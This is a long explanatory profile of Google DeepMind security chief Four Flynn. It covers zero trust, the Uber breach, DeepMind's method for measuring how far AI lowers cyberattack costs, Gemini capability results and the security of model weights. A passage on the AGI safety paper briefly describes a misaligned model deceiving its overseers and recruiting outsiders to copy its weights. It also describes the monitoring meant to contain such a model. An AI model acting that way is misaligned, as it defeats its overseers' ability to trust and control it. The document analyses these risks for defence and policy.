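# Four Flynn on frontier AI security and cyber capabilities at Google DeepMind

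## Who Four Flynn is and the security ideas he works with

John "Four" Flynn is a computer security executive who has run security at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, since May 2024. He previously held security posts at Google, Facebook, Uber and Amazon. His public work covers how advanced AI affects computer security and how the companies that build such AI can protect it.

An AI laboratory has a security problem that most software companies do not, because its most valuable property is a set of files called model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights take an enormous amount of computing to produce but very little to copy. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own machines and alter it, for example by retraining it to drop the refusals its developer built in. The models are also tools, and one that can spot the mistakes in a large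 program is as useful to someone who wants to break into that program as to the people who maintain it.

Flynn has shared his views publicly in interviews, company announcements and research papers. The interviews include SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* and an episode of Google DeepMind's own podcast, *Pt.1 Beyond Phishing* (2025). He often signs the announcements with a colleague, as in *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025), which presented an AI agent that repairs flaws in software. He is also one of several authors on two research papers from 2025, one on measuring how much AI helps attackers and one on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can understand, learn and work across different fields. The interviews are the best guide to his own views, because the announcements are meant to promote products and the papers rarely show which ideas are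 his.

### Career

From 2005 to 2011 Flynn managed Google's security operations team, which watches for intrusions and responds to them. He then moved to Facebook, where he was director of information security, according to SecurityWeek and his own written statement for a 2018 Senate hearing. In the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the hearing, *Data Security and Bug Bounty Programs* (2019), Senator Jerry Moran introduces Flynn and credits him with "leading Infrastructure Security" at Facebook. That may have been the part of the work that he ran.

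In July 2015 Flynn became chief information security officer (CISO) at Uber, the executive in charge of protecting a company's systems and data, and he later held a CISO post at Amazon. He told SecurityWeek that his approach is "a very technical one with an engineering background", and that this helps him reconcile the risks he sees with what developers are trying to build.

Flynn still appears to be in his post in late 2026, despite a change in the laboratory's leadership. On 5 August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, reported that Demis Hassabis was handing over Google DeepMind and that four senior figures, including Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, were leaving to found a company. Four weeks later, Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced a programme that gives governments and selected partners access to Google's security models.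 He signed it "Vice President - Security and Privacy", without mentioning Google DeepMind. In the autumn of 2025, his title in Kotsovinos and Flynn's *How we're securing the AI frontier* had been "VP of Security for Google DeepMind". The change probably means little, since SecurityWeek had already used the longer title, together with the laboratory's name, about a year after he started.

### Operation Aurora and zero trust

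Much of Flynn's thinking stems from Operation Aurora, a 2009 break-in at Google that he helped detect and respond to while managing the company's security operations. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* describes a sophisticated nation-state attack that led to the theft of intellectual property and hit at least 20 other companies. Google made the attack public in 2010.

The attack began with a flaw in a web browser. All complex software contains bugs, which Flynn defined for the Senate in 2018 as unintentional imperfections in code. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use, and a patch is a change to the software that removes it. In August 2009 an Israeli researcher, Meron Sellen, privately told Microsoft about a severe vulnerability in Internet Explorer that an attacker could exploit with a malicious link. Microsoft confirmed it the following month and scheduled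 a patch for half a year later, according to Cybereason's *Malicious Life Podcast*. The attackers had already started working on the same flaw in April.

Security specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day if the software's makers do not yet know about it or have not yet fixed it. The Internet Explorer flaw was a zero-day in both senses. Microsoft seems not to have known about it until August, and after that it still had not released a patch. Google's staff were equally exposed in both periods because they had no patch to install.

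On 14 December 2009, Heather Adkins and others in Google's security department noticed unusual activity that led back to a single message to an employee, according to Android Authority. The employee had received a malicious link in chat and clicked on it. The attack became known as Operation Aurora, after a file path in the attackers' software, according to Malicious Life.

Companies at the time mostly guarded the edge of their networks. A firewall kept outsiders out, but a machine inside it could reach a great deal without further checks. This defense fails once an attacker controls one machine inside, which can take only a single click. Flynn took two connected ideas from the experience. One is "assume breach", which means designing systems as though an intruder is already inside, so that no single compromised machine or account gives access to everything and the security team can see an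 intruder's movements. The other is zero trust, which means that no user or device gets access just by being inside the company network.

Flynn co-founded BeyondCorp, a Google project that put zero trust into practice. Under BeyondCorp, Google keeps an inventory of the devices it manages and gives each one a digital certificate that proves its identity. Employees reach internal applications through a gateway. For each request, the gateway checks who the person is, which device they are using, whether the device is in good order, and whether the person needs the application. The checks do not depend on the network, so they are the same for an employee in a café as for one in the office. Most of the rollout came after Flynn left Google in 2011.

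Suppose an attacker obtains an employee's password. Under the older model, the attacker could log in to the company network and look around. Under BeyondCorp, the password alone fails because the attacker's laptop has no certificate. An attacker who takes over the employee's own laptop, as in Aurora, can reach whatever that employee can reach but should get no further. Zero trust therefore limits the damage from a zero-day but doesn't prevent its use. It also offers less protection where many people need access to the most valuable files, which is a difficulty for an AI laboratory whose researchers work with model weights every day. Flynn still treats the approach as a strength. In September 2026, he credited Google's "pioneering zero-trust architecture" with helping to protect billions of accounts.

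### The Uber breach

On 14 November 2016, an anonymous person emailed Uber's security team, claiming to have the company's data and demanding a six-figure sum. The breach did not involve a zero-day. Flynn led the technical response and described the breach to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of John Flynn* (Flynn, 2018).

Within 24 hours his team had traced the data to backup files that Uber kept on Amazon's cloud service. Opening those files required a credential, in effect a password for software. Uber's engineers had left one in code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. The code was in a private area, but the intruders used valid Uber login details to get in, found the credential and used it to download data on about 57 million people. The files included names, email addresses and phone numbers for nearly all of them, and licence numbers for about 600,000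 drivers.

At every step, the intruders presented a valid credential to a system that required nothing more. Flynn told the senators that Uber already required multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for individual employees' accounts on Amazon's service. That requirement did not cover GitHub or the accounts that software uses. Afterwards Uber added a second factor on GitHub, restricted the network addresses from which software accounts could connect, and introduced credentials that expire automatically. These changes make a stolen credential less useful, which is the aim of zero trust. Flynn, who had helped to found BeyondCorp, had been Uber's CISO for 16 months when the breach came to light.

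The senators were more interested in how Uber responded. It paid the two intruders $100,000 through its bug bounty programme in exchange for assurances that they had destroyed the data. Flynn strongly defended such programmes, which reward outside researchers for finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Uber's had begun as a private trial with about two hundred researchers in 2015 and opened to the public in March 2016. By the time of the hearing, it had helped Uber resolve more than 800 vulnerabilities for about $1.3 million. That was roughly $1,600 each, about a sixtieth of the payment to the intruders.

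Flynn objected less to the size of the payment than to the use of a bug bounty programme to make it. In his account, a researcher finds a weakness and reports it, whereas these intruders also exploited the weakness to download data and then demanded money. He concluded that a bug bounty programme "is not an appropriate vehicle" for dealing with extortion, though he acknowledged that the programme had helped Uber identify the intruders and obtain their assurances. His distinction is less clear for another group he described, people who report a flaw without exploiting it but demand payment, unaware that a bounty programme exists. Uber tried to steer them into the programme.

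Flynn conceded that Uber should have disclosed the breach. The company had told neither its users nor the authorities until November 2017, a year after the emails arrived. "There is no justification for that. We should have notified consumers", he told senators, as Axios' *Senators slam Uber over 2016 data breach* (2018) reported, and he added that the right people had not been in the room. His written statement also admitted the company's error, but said that he had not been actively involved in identifying the intruders or dealing with them. Joe Sullivan, the chief security officer to whom Flynn reported, had led the overall response. Flynn was still in his job when he testified, but Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had told senators in December 2017 that two employees who led the response had failed to disclose the breach and had lost their jobs.

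He was also speaking for a company under investigation, and his admissions matched what its new leadership had already said. Senator Richard Blumenthal went much further, calling the payment and the silence "almost a form of obstruction of justice". Flynn ended his written statement by supporting a single national standard on data security and breaches. Companies often prefer one federal rule to many state ones. At the same hearing, Senator Bill Nelson warned that no bill would be better than one that weakened consumers' existing protections.

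### The move to Google DeepMind

Explaining to SecurityWeek why he joined Google DeepMind, Flynn said that security work clearly benefits an employer, but it is harder to feel that it benefits humanity at large. He had come to see AI as the most important technology in a long time, with many open questions about how to secure it. He had taught himself much of the subject on the side and said he "just had to drop everything and do it."

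Flynn was thinking more of AGI than of present systems. When the interviewer asked whether AI conflicts with human rights, he declined to comment on that and replied that AGI "is coming", that many people are working on it, and that he would feel good about helping to make it as safe as possible. This is a common argument among people who work on safety inside AI companies. It assumes that others will build AGI anyway, and it will persuade few people who think the leading laboratories themselves determine how fast AGI arrives.

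In the same interview, Flynn contrasted AI with the systems he had spent his career defending. He said older cybersecurity is "arguably more deterministic". A conventional program in the same state gives the same output for the same input. An engineer who finds a vulnerability can reproduce it, patch it and run the attack again to confirm that it now fails. Flynn pointed out that an AI system will quite often answer the same prompt in two different ways.

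This happens because a language model calculates, at each step, a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. An early difference in wording affects everything that follows. SecurityWeek's interviewer, Kevin Townsend, asked whether the word "probabilistic" disguises a poor understanding of how AI works, and suggested that "chaotic" might be better, meaning determined by fixed rules but too complex to predict. Flynn thought "probabilistic" was a fair description. Both views are partly right. An operator can turn off the random choice, and the model will then give nearly the same answer to the same prompt each time. But a slightly different prompt may still produce a very different answer, and attackers can rephrase their prompts.

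A defender can therefore conclude much less from one successful test than before. Suppose an AI system rejects a certain kind of malicious instruction 99% of the time. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. A conventional patch that works has no such failure rate. Flynn said only that the probabilistic view "lends itself to different ways of thinking about defense", but the assume-breach principle is easy to apply here. A company that expects its model to fail some of the time will limit what the model can reach when it does. He also said that humility is the quality a security leader needs most, because people in AI security face so many unknowns.

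### Uplift and the Frontier Safety Framework

People who study the dangers of AI models use the word uplift for the extra ability, speed or scale that a model gives an attacker, compared with what the attacker could do without it. A model that explains a well-known hacking technique provides little uplift if the attacker could have found the same explanation with a search engine. A model that does a week of an expert's work in an hour provides a lot, even if the expert could have done all of it. The same ability can also help defenders. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, presented a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities, but limited it to governments and trusted partners because attackers could use it too.

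Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is its policy for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and deciding what protection they need. The company published the first version in May 2024, the month Flynn arrived. The framework is based on critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google DeepMind sets these thresholds for several kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, and tests its models to notice when one is getting close to a threshold.

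There are two kinds of safeguards. The first protects the model's weights, since a thief who copies them can ignore any restriction the company places on the model's use. The second controls how people use the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring for misuse or restricting access. The framework is company policy, not law, so Google DeepMind itself chooses the thresholds, runs the tests and judges the results. Judging the results is especially hard for cyberattacks, because a high score on a hacking exercise does not show how much cheaper or easier a real attack has become.

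## Measuring how much AI lowers the cost of a cyberattack

In March 2025, eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Flynn, proposed a way to estimate how much help from an AI model lowers the cost of a cyberattack. Their paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025, revised in April), covers what attacks cost before what models can do.

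### The cost argument

Complex attacks are rare because they usually include phases that take a great deal of time, money or skill, such as finding a vulnerability that nobody has patched and writing software that exploits it reliably. Finding a single zero-day can take an expert months. A government agency or a rich criminal group can pay for that work, but most other people who want to do the same damage cannot.

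AI may automate parts of the expensive phases. If it does, more people will be able to afford complex attacks, and the groups that already carry them out will be able to run more. Rodriguez and colleagues call this the cost collapse argument. They conclude that the main danger of advanced AI in computer security is a steep fall in the cost of expensive work, and that tests should measure how much a model lowers the cost of each phase.

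Most tests of AI models measure skill rather than how much a model would save an attacker. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find a hidden piece of text in a test system, and its score is the share of challenges it solves. Knowledge tests consist of questions about security, often multiple choice. Both give some idea of how good a model is, but a security team can do little with the result. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of a model that scores well at reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. A company cannot tell from that score whether it should buy new protection or change its plans for responding to an intrusion. A model can also be impressive at a task and still save attackers very little, for example if they can already do the task in an afternoon.

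### The attack chain

To measure savings by phase, the authors used the Cyberattack Chain, a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven phases. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target. In weaponization, the attacker prepares tools, such as malicious software built around a particular vulnerability. Delivery gets the tools to the target, and exploitation uses the vulnerability to run them. During installation, the attacker secures a lasting foothold. Command and control is the channel through which the attacker then sends instructions. In the last phase, actions on objectives, the attacker carries out the goal of the attack, such as stealing files or shutting down a system.

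Attacks differ greatly in which stages take the most effort. In Operation Aurora, the attackers needed a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in Internet Explorer, but only a single chat message to deliver it. The people who broke into Uber in 2016 needed hardly any weaponization because they logged in with valid credentials.

The authors combined the chain with MITRE ATT&CK, a large catalogue of attackers' goals and methods that the non-profit MITRE compiled from real incidents. The chain gives the order of events, and testers can use the catalogue to choose realistic tasks within each phase.

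### From real attacks to a cost score

Rodriguez and colleagues want to track the price of cyberattacks the way statistical offices measure inflation, by repeatedly pricing the same basket of goods. Their "basket of cyber goods" is made up of typical attacks.

To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. They also used incident records from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a public database of major attacks. They chose seven types of attack that are common, cause serious damage and seem likely to benefit from AI:

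- phishing, which tricks people with deceptive messages
- malware, or malicious software
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system until it stops working
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the databases behind websites
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks

The collection appears to be based largely on Google's records of how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, its family of AI models. If so, it leaves out attackers who used another company's model or whom Google did not recognise. It also shows what people tried, which may not have worked. Many of the examples are mundane, such as looking up published vulnerabilities or making fraudulent emails more persuasive.

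After choosing the basket, the authors look for bottlenecks, the phases that account for a large share of an attack's total cost. They then design tests of those phases under conditions that resemble a real attack, with incomplete information and working defences. They suggest recording how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and whether it can repeat the work against many targets. They would then combine the results into a "cost differential score" for each model, with a higher score meaning a greater effect on the cost of attacks.

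Defenders could use the same measurements. Security measures work largely by making attacks more expensive, so a company could test how much of the saving from AI a particular measure cancels out. Teams that imitate attackers to test a company's defences could focus on the phases of an attack where AI helps most.

### What ten experts estimated

To check where the bottlenecks are, the authors asked ten offensive security experts at Google, who specialise in attacking systems, what it would take to repeat thirteen historical attacks. The authors chose attacks from 2010 onwards that caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm. The list includes Stuxnet, the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the Equifax data breach.

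Each expert received detailed descriptions of two attacks. For each phase, the expert estimated the days of work and direct spending that a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI. Seven of the attacks had two assessors, who read each other's reasoning and could revise their figures. The other six had one assessor, and a second expert gave anonymous feedback. The authors converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted any phase that made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost as a bottleneck.

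| Phase | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.94% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% | $525,000 | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.82% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.30% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.40% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Installation | 3.20% | $8,300 | 2 |

Weaponization and reconnaissance together account for more than half of the average attack's cost. The large dollar figure for actions on objectives comes almost entirely from SolarWinds. Without that attack, the phase's cost falls to $16,500, or 11% of the total.

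Multiplying a phase's share of the cost by the saving in that phase gives the saving on the whole attack. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an AI model cuts the cost of weaponization by 90% and changes nothing else. The average attack becomes 0.90 × 35.94% ≈ 32% cheaper. If the model also cuts the cost of reconnaissance by 90%, the saving rises to 0.90 × (35.94% + 19.20%) ≈ 50%. Even if both phases cost nothing, about 45% of the original cost would remain, so a model would have to help in nearly every phase to make attacks ten times cheaper.

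Individual attacks can differ greatly from the average. Judging by the published figures, actions on objectives accounted for nearly all of the estimated cost of SolarWinds, so cheaper weaponization would barely have changed the total. The thirteen attacks are among the most damaging in recent history, whereas the basket includes common attacks on websites, which may have quite different bottlenecks.

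The dollar figures raise a harder problem for the argument. The phase averages add up to roughly $840,000, most of it from SolarWinds. That is less than two years of one expert's pay at the paper's rate, and far more groups could raise that sum than have ever carried out an attack on this scale. The estimates are probably too low, because the experts were costing an attack they already knew had worked and could leave out the dead ends. But money is also only part of what stops people. A group may have funds and still know nobody able and willing to write a working exploit. A model that writes one removes that group's main obstacle, and a one-third saving badly understates that change. The paper does include lost barriers of expertise in its argument, but an average share of cost is a poor measure of them.

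### The test of Gemini 2.0 Flash

The researchers tested their method on one model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's line of smaller, faster models. They used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI. The challenges were private, so the answers were unlikely to be in the model's training data. For each challenge, the model received a goal, a description of the system and a way to run up to 30 commands.

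The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial challenges, which only checked that it could follow instructions, and 4 of the 8 easy ones. It also solved 4 of the 28 medium challenges, which take several steps, and 1 of the 12 hard ones, which are difficult even for experienced professionals.

The model solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (staying hidden during and after an attack), 30% in malware development, about 11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages fit totals of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16. With groups that small, one more success in reconnaissance would have doubled that score.

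Rodriguez and colleagues found that the model often made simple errors in its commands, such as inventing options that do not exist. It also fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. They suggest that it did better at operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of flawless commands. If so, the high score partly reflects the form of the challenges and is weak evidence that AI helps attackers most with hiding.

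The authors judged that this model could not give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", and that AI at the time mainly let them work faster and at a larger scale. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) presented a more general conclusion to the public in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, writing that, in isolation, "present-day AI models are unlikely to enable breakthrough capabilities". A test of one small model gives little support to a claim about all of them. They also wrote that existing tests neglect the ways attackers avoid detection and keep their access, and that AI could be particularly effective there. Their criticism of existing tests is fair, but their own evidence that AI could be particularly effective in these areas was a handful of solved challenges.

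The paper does not contain the cost score that the method was meant to produce. Instead, the authors published solve rates and a heat map of where AI might reduce costs in six of their seven types of attack. To turn a solve rate into a cost saving, they would have needed to know how long the model's work took, how much of it a person had to correct, and how long an expert would have needed for the same task. They chose challenges that matched the bottlenecks, which is an improvement on a general test, but the results still mostly measured skill.

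### Gemini's results since then

The test result was out of date within months. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the Gemini 2.5 models of mid-2025 solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 that November. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first to reach Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks, a warning line it sets below the critical capability level. Google concluded that none of the three models had reached the critical level.

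The rise from 1 hard challenge solved to 11 needs careful interpretation because the test conditions had changed. By late 2025 the model could search the web and run its own scripts. Google gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. With 200 attempts, even a model that succeeds 1% of the time will probably solve a challenge. This scoring method is a sensible way to look for danger, since attackers can also try again, though 200 attempts against a real company would give its defenders many chances to notice. The method is less useful for estimating cost, because a challenge solved once in 200 attempts counts the same as one solved every time. The rise from 6 to 11 is a better guide to progress, since Google presents those two results together as scores on the same challenges.

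Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the challenges that Flynn and his co-authors introduced eight months earlier. Google had expected this and had commissioned 13 harder ones, each simulating a complete attack with several stages. The model might have to study a network, break into one machine, explore further from there and break into another. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. It could do most of the separate tasks in an attack but could not yet combine them.

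Google was still using the 2025 method at that point. Its staff had worked through major historical attacks with experts, estimating the cost of each phase and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. They treated the challenges as a proxy for the average saving a model would offer an attacker. The company's experts then decided whether the model had reached the critical level, which Google defines as enough uplift in high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". If they cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, Google's rule is to record that finding and add safeguards accordingly.

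To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, the experts need more than an estimate of how much it lowers the cost of an attack. They also have to judge how many more attacks the lower cost would lead to, how much harm those attacks would do, and how well defenders would adapt. The 2025 framework offers little help with those questions, so two experts could agree on the saving and still reach different decisions.

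In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in a third-party tracker of company documents. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, from an industry body for AI developers, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range (a realistic simulated environment for practising attacks) built by the UK AI Security Institute. These tests differ from Google's, so the scores are not comparable, but leading models are now clearly more capable than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which performed weakly.

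### The restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its next major model, on 30 September 2026. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, described it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google offered it first to a select group of trusted defenders through its Fairwind Program, and said that it had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. These defenders received the model without its cyber guardrails, the restrictions that stop it from helping with attacks. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that developers, businesses and consumers would get access later.

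Removing the guardrails makes sense for this group because a defender who suspects a flaw often has to show that an attacker could exploit it, and a model that refuses to discuss exploits is little help with that. But without guardrails, the defenders' version poses the full risk if it reaches the wrong people.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. Its cybersecurity chapter covers how attackers might use the model, how its capabilities compare with the critical level, and tests by outside evaluators. Google separately tested how much cyber misuse its safeguards cover and how well they withstand attempts to bypass them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety work on the model. Popa was also the second author of the 2025 framework.

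Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case, a documented argument that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable, before the company gives outsiders access to a model that reaches the critical level for cyberattacks. Google can treat a small, private release as less risky than a public one. It can also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

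Google limited another release in late October, when it restricted the newer Gemini 4 Carbon to trusted defenders, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article from an AI-assisted news site. The public test scores came from runs without guardrails, so they better indicate what a vetted defender or someone who stole the model could do with it than what an ordinary customer could.

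A staged release lets defenders use the model to find flaws faster and at lower cost before attackers can. This head start lasts only while Google controls who can use the model and nobody steals its weights.

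## Keeping model weights from being stolen

In April 2025, Google DeepMind set out its thinking on protecting weights from theft in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a paper on how the company plans to prevent the worst harms from AGI. Flynn is among the last named of its thirty authors. He is not marked as a core contributor, although Raluca Ada Popa, who worked with him on the cyberattack framework, is. The paper is therefore a better guide to the company's position than to his own.

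### The four kinds of risk

The paper is about severe harm, meaning harm big enough to significantly damage humanity. For illustration, its authors imagine an AI system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They sort the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as a hacker who gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure.
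- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** an AI system causes harm without knowing it. One that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault. Competition that pushes every developer to cut back on safety would be an example.

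The paper addresses only misuse and misalignment, leaving out mistakes and structural risks. Its authors expect ordinary engineering practice, such as testing and gradual release, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely, because mistakes involve no adversary. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a single company cannot create. Leaving out structural risks matters for weight security, because a company's incentive to spend too little on security is partly a structural problem.

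To prevent misalignment, the authors would use AI systems to help people judge answers too difficult to judge alone, and train the model on those judgements. In case the training fails, they would restrict the model's access and monitor its work, as they would with an employee who may be untrustworthy. Protecting the weights helps here too, since a misaligned model might recruit an outsider to help copy them.

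### Why theft defeats other safeguards

Refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions all leave a model's dangerous abilities in its weights. Shah and colleagues write that removing those abilities would be ideal, but that nobody has managed to do this reliably and that it might interfere with legitimate uses.

A thief can retrain the model and run it elsewhere, so theft defeats all of these safeguards at once. A developer can't reverse a theft the way it can repair a faulty monitoring system, and the stolen copy may become more dangerous as people find better ways to use it.

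The more harm a model could do, the better its developer should protect the weights. But strong security is expensive and slows research, so Shah and colleagues use tests to decide when a model needs it. If a model could not cause severe harm even without safeguards, it needs neither safeguards nor strong security. If it could, the developer adds both, and then a separate team tries to defeat them. That team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might put in much more effort.

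Tests work better for deciding when to release a model than for deciding when to protect it. A company can delay a release until the results are in, but the weights exist as soon as training ends, and a thief could take them before anyone has measured what the model can do. Google requires a full assessment of a new model only before its first release outside the company. Its alert thresholds reduce this gap, and it applies some protections early. Even so, security has to be ready before a dangerous model exists, so the company has to act on a forecast. Shah and colleagues suggest using forecasts to decide when to start preparing.

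### Limiting who can reach the weights

The paper groups its security measures under access control, hardening of the computing environment, and encrypted processing. One of its main aims is to reduce the number of people who can access the weights on their own. It proposes doing this by building interfaces through which researchers can do their normal work, then concentrating on securing those interfaces.

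For example, a researcher who wants to retrain a model could submit the data and instructions to a service running on the machines that hold the weights. The service would return test results but never the weights. It could also record each request and require a second person's approval for any that looked unusual. Someone who stole the researcher's password would then get access to the service, subject to its checks, but not to the weights. This partly solves the problem zero trust has with valuable files that many people need.

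A computer normally has to decrypt a file before using it, and an intruder on that machine can copy the file at that moment. Encrypted processing would prevent this by keeping the model weights encrypted while the computer works on them.

The people who maintain the interfaces may still have broad access, and attackers will look for flaws in them. Research also changes quickly, so people will keep asking for exceptions for experiments the interfaces do not support, and each exception gives a thief another way in.

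Flynn appears to have said little publicly about protecting weights specifically. In June 2026 he told Fortune that an AI agent's permissions should be based on its task rather than a job role. That fits his long-standing support for zero trust, but it does not show that he devised the measures in the paper.

### RAND's five security levels

Google describes how strong its security should be using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) examines what it would take to protect weights from a range of attackers, and aims to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that an organisation can probably stop:

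1. amateurs
2. professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies
5. operations to which those agencies give top priority

Levels 4 and 5 differ in how much effort the attacker makes. A state agency may routinely try to break into many companies, but it can also spend years and use its best people on a single target.

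RAND also lists concrete measures for each level. Google follows the goals of the levels but does not commit to those measures, which RAND says are not a complete standard. So an outsider cannot check Google's level by going through RAND's list.

### What Google's framework recommends

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) first recommended security levels for its critical capability levels, the framework's thresholds for severe harm. Google added a threshold for manipulation that September. Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan wrote that version's announcement, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. Flynn has therefore publicly supported the framework, though it is company policy. The latest version, from April 2026, raised the recommended security level for all three kinds of misuse.

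| Threshold | What the model can do | Level, September 2025 | Level, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm at severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
| Cyber uplift | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing additional harm at severe scale | 2 | 2+ |
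| AI research acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | 3 |
| AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | 4 |

Level 2+ is Google's addition to the scale. It starts from RAND's level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Google's examples include background checks for people with sensitive access, an insider-threat team, exercises that imitate advanced attackers, and staff ready to respond at any hour. The April version also covers attackers who alter the weights without stealing them, and suggests checking training data for signs of tampering.

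Level 2+ is a bigger step than its name suggests, because insiders and well-resourced criminals are roughly the attackers that RAND's level 3 is meant to stop. But Google doesn't list measures to prevent people from accessing the weights on their own until level 3. A model that greatly helped cyberattackers could therefore meet the recommendation even if some employees could copy it by themselves. Google may well prevent that in practice, since it says its levels are minimums and its actual security is often stronger.

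Google can also accept security below the recommended level if it judges the existing measures adequate, for instance because they match what other companies apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the higher standard, especially for insider threats, but criticised the framework for not explaining who makes which decisions or what happens when internal teams disagree. Those omissions matter more because Google can make exceptions to its own recommendations.

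### Why cyber models stay at level 2+

Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but it recommends a security level that is not meant to stop them. It argues that automated defence and wider changes in society could limit the damage after a theft, so stronger security would not be worth the harm to innovation.

This view has some merit. Leading state agencies already employ experts who can carry out complex attacks, so a stolen model may help them less than it would help a group without them. Defenders can also use the original model, or a newer one, to find and fix the flaws that a thief would look for.

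But defenders can respond to a theft only if they know about it, and a state that had copied the weights unnoticed would want to keep the theft secret. Google's argument is strongest once similar models are widely available and defenders have had time to use them, and weakest just after training, when the developer may be the only one with the model. A restricted release, like that of Gemini 4 Argon, is supposed to give defenders a head start during that early period. How much a theft would matter then depends on how quickly defenders can find and repair flaws.

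Google also recommends level 2+ for chemical and biological weapons, but its reasoning is different. It says that defences against some of these threats are hard to build, which makes a leak especially dangerous. It still chose level 2+ because the people such a model would help most, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to be able to steal it. However, those people could still get the model if a criminal syndicate or a state stole the weights and then sold or published them.

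### Level 4 and the rest of the field

Google recommends level 3 for models that have greatly accelerated AI research, because a thief could use one to develop more powerful models. It does not recommend a higher level because it expects the acceleration to come from many models built into a company's way of working, which makes the weights alone less valuable. It recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate the research. A thief with enough computing power could use such a model to reach far more dangerous capabilities quickly, which Google says "could be catastrophic".

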